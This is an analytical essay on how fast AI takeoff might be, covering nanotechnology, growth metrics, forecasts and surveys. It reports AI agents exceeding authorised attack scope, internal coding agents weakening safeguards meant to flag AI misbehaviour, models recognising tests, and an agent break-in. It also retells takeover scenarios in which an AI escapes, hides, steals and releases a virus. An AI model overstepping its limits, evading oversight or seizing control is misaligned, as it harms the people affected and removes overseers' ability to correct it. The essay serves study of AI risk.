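People also noticed the failures and responded. OpenAI built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's staff also shifted towards safety work, with their recorded contributions to safety and alignment rising by 77% between January and September, partly because of the July incident. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

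People hoped warning shots would prompt this kind of response, but there are reasons to doubt it was enough. In another of METR's notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the environment looks fake. A score of 0% is less reassuring if the model may have recognised the test. Such failures also continued after July. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

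On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on Astra to more secure systems because it had early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to the company's figures, the chips assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week. But researchers moved much of this capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. The restriction probably made Astra safer to work on, but it hardly reduced the total amount of this kind of training, so it did little to slow AI progress.

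A company sees its agents misbehave at once, while the public has to wait for a disclosure. Anthropic also removed much of METR's best evidence on the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues think existing reporting rules do not adequately cover the use of AI in companies' own research. Christiano expected weaker systems to alarm the world before dangerous ones arrived. They did alarm many people in 2026, but governments still had to rely largely on what the companies chose to publish.

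These events resemble Kokotajlo's story of gradual, profitable and visibly flawed AI more than his fast-takeoff route. Everything before the point of no return in that story has a counterpart in 2026, but the point of no return itself does not. A sudden jump could still happen, particularly if research keeps accelerating, but it would start from systems that are already powerful and that people have some reason to fear.

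### Danger without an intelligence explosion

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that danger from AI may not depend on an intelligence explosion. If he is right, much of the dispute over the return to research matters less than it seems, because several other routes to catastrophe would remain even if AI self-improvement stalled.

The agents in the Hugging Face break-in did not have to become smarter during the attack. There were hundreds of them, they could share what they learned, and the barriers around them were weaker than OpenAI had believed. Each of these conditions can get worse while the underlying model stays the same. A company that doubles its number of chips can run twice as many agents, and a customer who gives an agent more passwords increases the damage it can do.

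Chan and colleagues describe a second route, although their main concern is an explosion. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient. The harmful use therefore takes effect sooner than the protective one. This is Kokotajlo's comparison with protection in place of growth, and it holds at any speed of AI progress, as long as a person or an AI is able and willing to cause the harm.

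Slower progress would still give defenders time to repair software, improve containment and build up supplies before attackers gained the next advantage. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace in areas like cybersecurity, where both sides work mostly on computers. AI systems might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before they were superhuman at everything, which would leave society more time to respond.

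Smith's argument therefore supports the claim that danger could come before growth, and makes that claim less dependent on a fast takeoff. The argument is more convincing for severe harm than for a permanent loss of control, because the agents of 2026 ran on computers that people owned, powered and could switch off. An AI would need machines its opponents couldn't reach, and a way to keep them running, to survive a determined effort to stop it, and so far agents have done damage only through software.

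## Nanobots as a route to power and as a measure of takeoff

An AI that took power by hacking, persuasion or force would still need people to run its power stations and replace its chips. Nanobots appear in takeoff scenarios because they would end this dependence. A microscopic machine that could copy itself using sunlight and common elements, and build other things on instruction, would do the work of mines, factories and workers. Its owner would have no reason to trade with anyone. Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with this technology "does not wait for you to buy things from it", in an older passage included in the discussion of *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023), a critique by a computational physicist who writes as titotal.

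Power gained this way would barely show up in GDP, because statisticians measure production mainly from what firms and households report. If an AI's machines built a power plant from air and sunlight for the AI's own use, nobody would report it. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave a related reason for expecting growth to stay on trend until the end. He thought that world output tends to return to its usual path after a disturbance, but that an AI that built a system of nanomachines could leave that path without being pushed back.

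Self-copying could also make the change very fast. A machine one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If the number of machines doubles every hour, one machine becomes a tonne of them after 60 doublings, or two and a half days. If the number doubles once a day, the same growth takes two months.

### From Drexler to Yudkowsky

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 talk that factories could build smaller factories, and so on down to machines that place individual atoms. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made this idea famous. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers" that would transform medicine, industry and space travel. He also saw the danger and linked it to AI from the start. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes his warning that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines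 pose basic threats to people".

Drexler's later book *Nanosystems* (1992) grew out of his doctoral thesis and is much more technical. It analyses mechanosynthesis, which means building things by mechanically holding reactive molecules in position so that they bond where the designer wants, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random. Drexler chose designs he could analyse over designs that might work best. For instance, the computers he designed use sliding diamond rods, because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronics on the same scale.

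Drexler later moved away from free-living machines. By 2003 he was describing desktop nanofactories with conveyors and computers, and "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, cites a 2004 paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix on the advantages of such factories over microscopic self-copying machines. He also told Open Philanthropy that the manufacturing he had in mind does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. The nanobots in AI scenarios are therefore closer to his 1986 book than to his later work. Unlike a free-living machine, a desktop factory needs somebody to supply it with power and raw materials.

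Yudkowsky made nanobots part of the argument about AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he says that a sufficiently capable AI could gain overwhelming power that does not depend on human infrastructure. He calls nanotechnology his "lower-bound model" of how it could do this. He argues that published calculations already describe machines that seem physically possible and would be enough to defeat humanity. He expects a superintelligence to find something at least as good, and probably something he has not thought of.

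*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a superintelligence might find a faster method than nanobots, so the nanobot scenario is not a prediction of what an AI would use. Another part of the supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, says it is hard to predict exactly which technologies a superintelligence would develop, but easier to predict that they would come close to the limits of physics.

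But Drexler's calculations, if they are right, put a lower bound only on what physics permits, not on what the first superhuman AI could build within a few months. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this gap and guess that this kind of engineering is mostly a matter of thinking and that the testing need not take long. The scenario depends on that guess being right, because a technology that arrived 20 years after the AI would not make takeoff sudden.

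### What living cells prove

Self-copying molecular machines are possible, because nature already contains them. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre across, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Inside every cell, ribosomes read genetic instructions and assemble the proteins they specify. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo around the cell, takes up to 200 steps a second.

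Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do much better than cells. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are far weaker than the bonds between the carbon atoms in diamond. Evolution also builds by small changes, each of which normally has to be useful, so it rarely finds a design that needs several new parts at once. They point out that freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, always at molecular scale. Human engineers have beaten biology in many areas. For example, aircraft carry far more than birds, and transistors switch far faster than neurons.

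However, cells do not prove that a stronger, drier and more versatile kind of machine can copy itself. *Grey goo is unlikely* examines the ways nanobots might improve on life and finds problems with each. A machine made largely of a rare material would have trouble collecting enough of it to reproduce outside a controlled environment. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing because they run out of iron. A machine that melted its building material, as most 3D printers do, could not keep one part hot and another cool at such a small scale.

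A more general objection is that cells already process information using close to the minimum energy that physics allows. A contributor to *Will nanotech biotech be what leads to AI doom* expects this to hold back the first human-level AI, but gives only about a 20% chance that even a superintelligence could never design nanobots vastly more capable than cells. The objection also seems limited, because a cell might use energy almost perfectly when it copies its genes and still be made of weak material.

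### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, was Drexler's best-known critic. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the available space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Baum introduces the four letters in which Smalley and Drexler debated this in 2003.

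Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together precisely without gripping each atom, and his machines would do the same. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they need water. A water-based assembler could make wood or bone but not steel, silicon or most of what modern technology relies on. Smalley asked what other chemistry Drexler had in mind, if any.

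Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machines would hold the reacting molecules in the right position in dry conditions and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

Smalley's first argument failed because it was about a machine that Drexler had not designed. His last argument was much better. Experiments are needed to determine whether enough reactions work reliably, and hardly anyone had done them by 2003.

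The US Congress then asked for an independent assessment, which the National Research Council published as *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Its committee found that simple devices can already form by self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves. Complex devices are harder because errors accumulate. If one part in a million goes in the wrong place, a device with 1,000 parts will be perfect 99.9% of the time. A device with ten million parts will have ten errors on average, and only about one in 22,000 will have none. Cells and factories cope with this by checking and correcting their work, so a nanobot would need some way to do that too.

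The committee said that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but it could not tell how many reactions would work, how often they would fail, or how fast and efficient the machines would be. It recommended funding researchers who could test the ideas experimentally. It also compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rocket travel in space and to studies of space elevators. Engineers have built rockets but not a space elevator, so the comparison leaves open whether Drexler's machines will be built.

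### The attempt to build with diamond

Titotal describes a small group that tried to turn the theory into a machine. The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led this group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, from the early 2000s. The group planned to build with diamond and similar materials, which are stiff enough to hold molecules steady. It aimed to have large-scale molecular assembly working by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

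Nearly all of their published work was theoretical. One early study simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraw. The better of two versions failed in four out of five simulations because the atoms came away with the tool. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. The first study also found that two such tools would fuse if they touched, which would be a problem in a factory that needs enormous numbers of them.

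Only one experimental team took part. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images of the surface. Good images were needed to check whether an atom had gone where it should. The group switched to silicon and had more success, but it did not build anything atom by atom. The collaboration seems to have faded away in the early 2010s.

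Titotal concludes that diamond nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Moriarty said that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. Enthusiasts also have a poor forecasting record. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Failure by one small, underfunded group is weak evidence that something is impossible, but better evidence of where the difficulty lies. Within a year, the experimenters learned how hard diamond is to image, which the simulations had not revealed.

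Researchers have made real progress on other kinds of molecular machine. Chemists have built molecular lifts, muscles and axles, and won the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work. Some have raced "nanocars" with a top speed of 300 nanometres an hour, at which crossing a human finger would take about eight years. Others have made an arm that picks up a molecule and puts it down elsewhere. Titotal considers machines made of DNA the most promising, and one team has used them against tumours in mice.

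AI has advanced fastest in protein design. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape. In 2025 Baker's group published enzymes, designed from scratch with AI's help, that carry out a multi-step reaction, though chemists still had to make and test many candidates. These results bring machines made of protein closer but do much less for machines made of diamond. Nobody has publicly shown a programmable non-biological machine that can build a copy of itself.

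### Thinking time and laboratory time

Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2 as a warning to sceptics. They used to object that even a superintelligence might need an absurdly large computer to work out how proteins fold. Then an AI far short of superintelligence largely solved the problem.

This is a fair point about protein folding, but AlphaFold 2 succeeded by learning from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. No comparable data exists for diamond machines. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that most of the necessary data would be specific to nanomachines, so an AI could not collect it by running harmless-looking experiments on something else. Calculation can replace only some of this data. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large systems, and titotal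 says that good approximations can take a supercomputer days or weeks. One of his readers replied that a patient AI could easily wait that long.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also in their supplement, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, most of it shopping. They answer that a smarter researcher also learns more from each experiment and can run more at once.

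Titotal's figure of 60 years is only a guess, but suppose half of that time is thinking and half is laboratory work. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 30 years. In the TasteVal study, the best AI model got 2.3 times as much from each experiment as human experts did. Those were experiments on computers, but a similar gain here would cut 30 years to 13. To finish in two years, the AI would have to get through the laboratory work 15 times as fast as people do.

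Running many experiments at once helps only if they don't depend on one another. If a project needs 500 steps, each of which takes a week and relies on the result of the last, it will take almost ten years whether one laboratory works on it or a thousand. Better reasoning could shorten the project by making some steps unnecessary. The main uncertainty is how many steps it could eliminate, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

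Kokotajlo and titotal discussed this question in the comments on titotal's post. Kokotajlo thought titotal had examined the wrong case, because the analysis assumed no intelligence explosion, while the scenario involves a million superintelligences working for a few years. He thought there was about a 50% chance that they would produce some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. Titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but did not expect even a million superintelligences to build a nanofactory that quickly. Kokotajlo said he had made up his 50% figure and suspected titotal's numbers were no better.

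They disagreed mainly about laboratories. Titotal argued that an AI working in secret would either have to rely on people to do the experiments at their own pace, or wait for people to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people could carry out the AI's instructions, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two. He was assuming superintelligences that cooperate with one another and have "an obedient human nation of servants". Titotal doubted that the superintelligences would cooperate, and expected somebody in that nation to warn the rest of the world.

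Kokotajlo's reply makes fast nanotechnology more believable, but it assumes an AI that commands an obedient nation and so already has enormous power. Such an AI would use nanobots to stop depending on the people who serve it, and the point of no return would probably have passed by then. An AI without such a nation would have to work in secret with borrowed equipment, and titotal's objection is strong in that case. Nanobots are therefore more plausible as a way to make power permanent than as a way to gain it.

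The failure of the diamond project also led titotal's readers to argue about how much a failed example should count. One compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who insists a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are safe, the passenger predicts the ship will hit a sandbar instead. He could be right, but his listeners should trust him a little less. Another reader replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were just one thing a saboteur might attack. The general claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity doesn't depend on diamond. But Yudkowsky chose this example because he thought it was well supported, so its problems should lower confidence that the physical part of a takeover would be quick.

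### Counting nanobots

Kokotajlo wrote that on the fast-takeoff route, growth would accelerate only after the point of no return, so "we might as well use 'number of nanobots created' as our metric." He was joking about the use of GDP as a metric, but the suggestion is worth taking literally.

In this scenario, the nanobot count would measure physical power better than GDP would. An AI with a tonne of working nanobots could reshape its surroundings even if it had never sold anything, so its power would show up in the count but not in GDP. A rise in the count would also be hard to confuse with a construction boom or a revision to software prices.

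A count of nanobots would be useless as a warning. Kokotajlo says that the point of no return could be the day an AI builds swarms of nanobots, but that it will probably come much earlier, when people deploy the AI, when it finishes training, or even years before that. The count would be zero on all of those earlier dates. If the nanobots doubled every hour, there would be a tonne of them about two and a half days after the first one was built. People might also be unable to count them, because a sensible AI would try to prevent it.

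The count would fail in other cases too. It would stay at zero if an AI took power through politics or hacking and never developed nanotechnology, and it would rise sharply without any loss of control if people developed nanobots safely for medicine.

The joke works because GDP has the same fault to a lesser degree. Both measure what AI has already done to the physical world or the economy, but the point of no return depends on what AI can do and whether people can still stop it. A useful warning has to come from something that changes earlier. For nanobots, that might be the number of automated laboratories or the size of the largest structure anyone has assembled atom by atom. Both would probably have to grow before the first nanobot appeared, and people could track them now.

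### The market value of AI projects

Kokotajlo preferred the market value of the leading AI projects to GDP as a measure of takeoff. The main advantage of market value is that share prices can rise years before profits arrive.

For example, suppose investors are sure that a company will earn $100 billion a year, starting in about five years. If they want a 10% return, those profits will be worth $1 trillion in five years, or about $620 billion today. If they give the company only a 20% chance of succeeding, its value today is about $124 billion. The price rises as investors grow more confident in the technology, while GDP hardly changes.

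A listed company's market value is public every day, and private companies reveal theirs when they raise money. But market value is an unreliable guide to catastrophic risk, because investors have little reason to price in a catastrophe in which they would lose everything and nobody could collect on a correct bet. If they did expect one, they would value future profits less and the price would fall, but it could also fall because AI was disappointing or interest rates had risen.

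Market value also misses AI that nobody intends to sell. The government project in Kokotajlo's companion story would have no share price, and AI companies' shares might fall because the government had taken their computers. The measure works best in the world Christiano expects, where companies sell each improvement as soon as they can.

### Five conditions

Kokotajlo defined the speed of takeoff by five conditions instead of a single number. A takeoff is slower the more fully these conditions hold in the period before the first major point of no return.

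| Condition | What people could measure beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shots | Reported cases of AI doing harm or escaping control | Depends on companies finding and disclosing them |
| Diversity of systems | How many separately trained models are in wide use | Separate models can share data, methods and flaws |
| Risk awareness | Opinion polls, new laws, spending on safety | Concern may not lead to action |
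| Number of leading projects | The gap in test scores between the best developers | Leaves out unreleased models |
| Strangeness of the period | Nothing obvious | People get used to strange events |

The number of leading projects is the easiest to measure, because the same tests can compare all public models. Warning shots can also be counted, but a low count may mean that AI is safe, that companies are keeping quiet, or that the systems are good at hiding what they do. The break-ins of 2026 became public because companies and investigators reported them.

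Diversity among AI systems is harder to judge, and it may not make them safer. Variety should help, because a flaw in one model affects every system that is a modified copy of it. But Kokotajlo points out that European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another. Rival AIs might likewise have conflicting goals and still share an interest in silencing the people who want to restrain them.

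Christiano expected people to be alarmed well before the most powerful systems arrived, but alarm matters only if it changes what people do. Yudkowsky replied that Covid alarmed everyone, yet the FDA still worked at a leisurely pace. Polls can measure alarm in advance, but they can't predict whether governments will act on it.

Strangeness is the vaguest of the five. Kokotajlo uses it to mean that important things are happening quickly and that new technologies have changed what people expected. By that description 2026 was a strange year, in which hundreds of AI agents joined in an attack on another company. But there is no scale for comparing its strangeness with that of 2025.

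A deeper problem is that the definition refers to the period before a point of no return, and nobody can be sure when that period begins or ends until afterwards. People can assess the five conditions this year, but they cannot know whether this year falls within that period.

The conditions describe how well prepared people would be, but they give little indication of how much time is left, which is what GDP was supposed to measure. The world could have frequent warning shots, a dozen competing companies and a worried public, and still be a month from losing control of AI. To estimate the time left, people need to measure directly what AI models can do, including models that companies have not released.

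### The scenario without nanobots

Kokotajlo's argument hardly depends on nanotechnology. He lists eight routes besides fast takeoff, and none of them requires it. Even in a fast takeoff, the point of no return comes before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that their guess about nanotechnology is not critical, and the takeover story in their book leaves out any general ability to build with atomic precision. They still think it most likely that a superintelligence would develop something at least as powerful.

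The claim that AI capability would jump also depends little on nanobots. A software intelligence explosion would happen inside data centres, so the AI could become far more capable than people before it had built any physical machine.

By contrast, Yudkowsky's most extreme version, in which everybody dies within seconds and the AI carries on alone, requires the AI to have its own means of production in place before anyone notices. Without nanobots or something like them, it would have to keep people alive and working, or replace them with ordinary robots. Either would take time, which people might use to resist.

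Even then, GDP might give little warning. Suppose an AI needed ten million robots to keep its computers and power stations running, and each cost $50,000. Together they would cost $500 billion, less than half of one percent of a year's world output. Building them over two years would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year. The robot count and price are both invented, and an AI that had to make its own chips might need far more machines, since chipmaking depends on thousands of specialised suppliers.

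But ten million robots would be much easier to notice than a swarm of nanobots. Somebody would have to build the factories, order the motors and deliver the machines, mostly through companies that keep accounts. A count of robots able to run power stations and chip plants without human help would therefore be more useful than a count of nanobots, since it would start to rise while people still did most of that work.

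## Surveys, forecasts and written scenarios

Davidson's probabilities for a short takeoff and Tadepalli's 49% both came from models with many guessed inputs. Other people have instead asked researchers, economists and forecasters what they expect, or have written out a takeoff as a story. Experts can consider things that no model includes, but it is hard for anyone else to check what their opinions are based on.

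### Twenty-five AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

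Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

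Each side had an explanation for why the other disagreed. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. One academic said that people who raise the subject at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. All of this may be true, in which case neither group's confidence is very informative.

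The 20 out of 25 figure is a weak estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who don't take the subject seriously are unlikely to spend an hour discussing it. The definitions were also loose. Field and colleagues told participants that an intelligence explosion would produce "exponential growth in AI capabilities", with each round faster than the last. In models of self-improvement, steady exponential growth is the borderline case and an explosion is faster than that, so two participants who both expected an explosion might have been imagining quite different futures.

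The counts from these hour-long interviews depend on how the answers are classified. Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve their best coding and research models for internal use. But when they used Claude to classify the transcripts, only half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected this, and a fifth expected public release.

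Participants in the study who expected companies to keep their research models secret argued that selling one helps competitors and uses up chips that the company needs for its own experiments. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both reported to be holding back much stronger models, though mainly because they were finding them hard to make safe. One forecasting researcher had said that keeping very advanced systems internal would be a sign of a fast takeoff. Another participant guessed that AI's time horizon, the length of task it can finish, was about five doublings short of 40 hours, which at four months per doubling meant spring 2027. The reported time horizon reached roughly a work week about six months before that.

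### Economists and forecasters

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran a larger and more careful survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They chose the economists from defined groups, such as those who had written about AI and faculty at leading departments, and reweighted the answers to correct for people who did not reply.

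Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and gave a probability to each. In the moderate case, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. Economists gave the moderate case 47% on average and the rapid case 14%. The combined probability of the moderate and rapid cases was 61% for economists, 62% for AI experts, 55% for superforecasters and 59% for the public.

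Yet the median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% in every group, including employees of AI companies, whose most prominent colleagues talk about growth of 10% or more. This median is above the usual official forecasts of about 2%, but slightly below the actual pace of the first three quarters of 2026.

The survey also asked what would happen if the rapid case came true. The median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate the US last sustained for a decade in the 1990s. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the economists' 80% interval as 1% to 7%, so even the top of the range is below the 9% that Kokotajlo regarded as noticeable. These low forecasts are remarkable because respondents were told to count a skill as achieved only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The economists were therefore imagining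 AI that was both very able and affordable, which excludes the stage in which AI does everything "but badly and expensively".

Forecasters who expected low growth cited slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some also mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk from AI, so their forecasts, like Moll and Imas's, do not imply that AI will be safe.

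It is hard to know how far to trust these forecasts, because economists know how long earlier technologies took to spread, but nobody has seen an economy in which machines can do most work. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario already has growth of 15% with AI doing about 30% of all work. The survey also closed before most of the events of 2026. In programming, the best agents came close to the moderate scenario four years early, although a 50% success rate is below the survey's standard of human reliability.

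### From ordinary growth to yearly doublings

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI could help with 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. In each of these, AI would cut labour costs by about 27%. He calculated that this would raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Several of the other low estimates use the same method with different inputs.

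The two high figures are model results rather than predictions. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated what would happen if AI could do all work within 20 years, and got growth of about 18% a year. The 30% figure comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, whose standard settings also lead to the automation of most tasks within two decades. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said he did not predict average growth of 30% over the next ten years. The differences among the 14 people on the list therefore don't all reflect disagreement about what will happen.

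Several prominent AI company insiders have also predicted double-digit growth. Moll and Imas, who themselves suggest 4 to 5%, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as predicting growth of 10 to 15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as predicting 30% or more. They also quote advice from Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they interpret as growth of 100% a year. But Douglas, as quoted, does not say how long each doubling would take, and two doublings in a decade would need only 15% a year.

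According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham thinks people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But in their survey, most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes remained when respondents assumed the same AI capabilities. Both could be right, since published models use very different assumptions about AI, while survey respondents who accept the same assumption still disagree about how AI would affect the economy. Disagreement about the economic effects is what matters for whether danger comes before growth, and better measurements of AI would not settle it.

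### Odds on a fast takeoff

Around the time of the 2021 debate, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance. Kokotajlo, using the term in its ordinary sense, gave it 70%. His estimate was about 85% under Christiano's definition, which is based on economic output, because he was persuaded by a list of everything a slow takeoff requires. AI able to double the economy has to be possible before any catastrophe, and it must not lead to superintelligence within four years. Developers have to build it, other people have to find large uses for it, and governments have to allow those uses. Yudkowsky endorsed the list.

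Such lists are persuasive because the probabilities multiply. If five independent conditions each have a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 17%. But the conditions on these lists are not independent, since people will look for uses for AI if it is useful. One could also write a similar list of conditions for a fast takeoff, such as that there are no profitable precursors and that chips don't hold research back.

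Christiano later raised his own figure to between 40 and 50%. In November 2026, speaking for himself shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he gave separate estimates for different outcomes and periods. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He put the chance of an actual AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate of nearly 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

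If a takeover needs a system of that strength, the first two numbers imply that such a system would have about a 30% chance of taking over within the year. The numbers are not a direct update of his odds on a fast takeoff. But if superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and a one-year doubling of output began soon afterwards, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first. The best-known defender of gradual takeoff therefore now takes seriously a future in which AI becomes dangerous while growth is still ordinary, which would probably count as a fast takeoff by his own definition. Progress could still be continuous in that future, as he always expected.

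Kokotajlo and his colleagues also moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all of its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

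The forecast changed mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used its estimate that progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

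This conclusion depends heavily on one assessment of one company. The low end of METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3, at which AI's share would be only about 1.2. The model gave the observed result such a low chance that it may also be wrong in ways that filtering its runs does not fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion about it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change is in the right direction but that some people are overreacting to a single report. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return that year but probably won't. He also lists six different events that people may mean by AI timelines, from a system with a particular skill to everyone's death. Two forecasters can seem to disagree by years when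 they mean different events.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that the gap was not very large and that even 20% called for serious planning. That seems right, and for most practical purposes their agreement matters more than the difference between their estimates.

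### Two stories of takeover

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe how they thought AI might develop from 2025 onwards. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a shorter story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published later that year, as an illustration rather than a dated forecast.

| | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI becomes dangerous | September 2027, when it has surpassed human AI researchers | During one night's run, before its release, in an unnamed year |
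| The economy at that time | AI industry booming, some office jobs lost, robot economy still to come | Ordinary |
| One system or many | Many copies of one company's model, and a Chinese rival | Many copies of one model |
| Step that carries the outcome | AI automates AI research | The AI escapes and nobody notices |

In *AI 2027*, AI takes over a growing share of the research at a leading company until people can no longer follow the work. The company then finds evidence that its best model is working against it, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue. If it continues, the AI gains the government's trust, helps build a huge robot economy, and kills almost everyone in 2030. Economic growth becomes extremely fast in this version, but only after people can no longer stop the AI. If the committee slows down, people survive, but a very small group holds most of the power.

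In the book, a company runs a new model called Sable overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous unsolved math problems. Sable works out how to keep its own goals through further training, and later copies itself out of the company. It hides, earns and steals money, and eventually releases an engineered virus that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Sable puts off building a smarter successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. So the early part of this takeover requires a sudden gain in ability but no runaway self-improvement.

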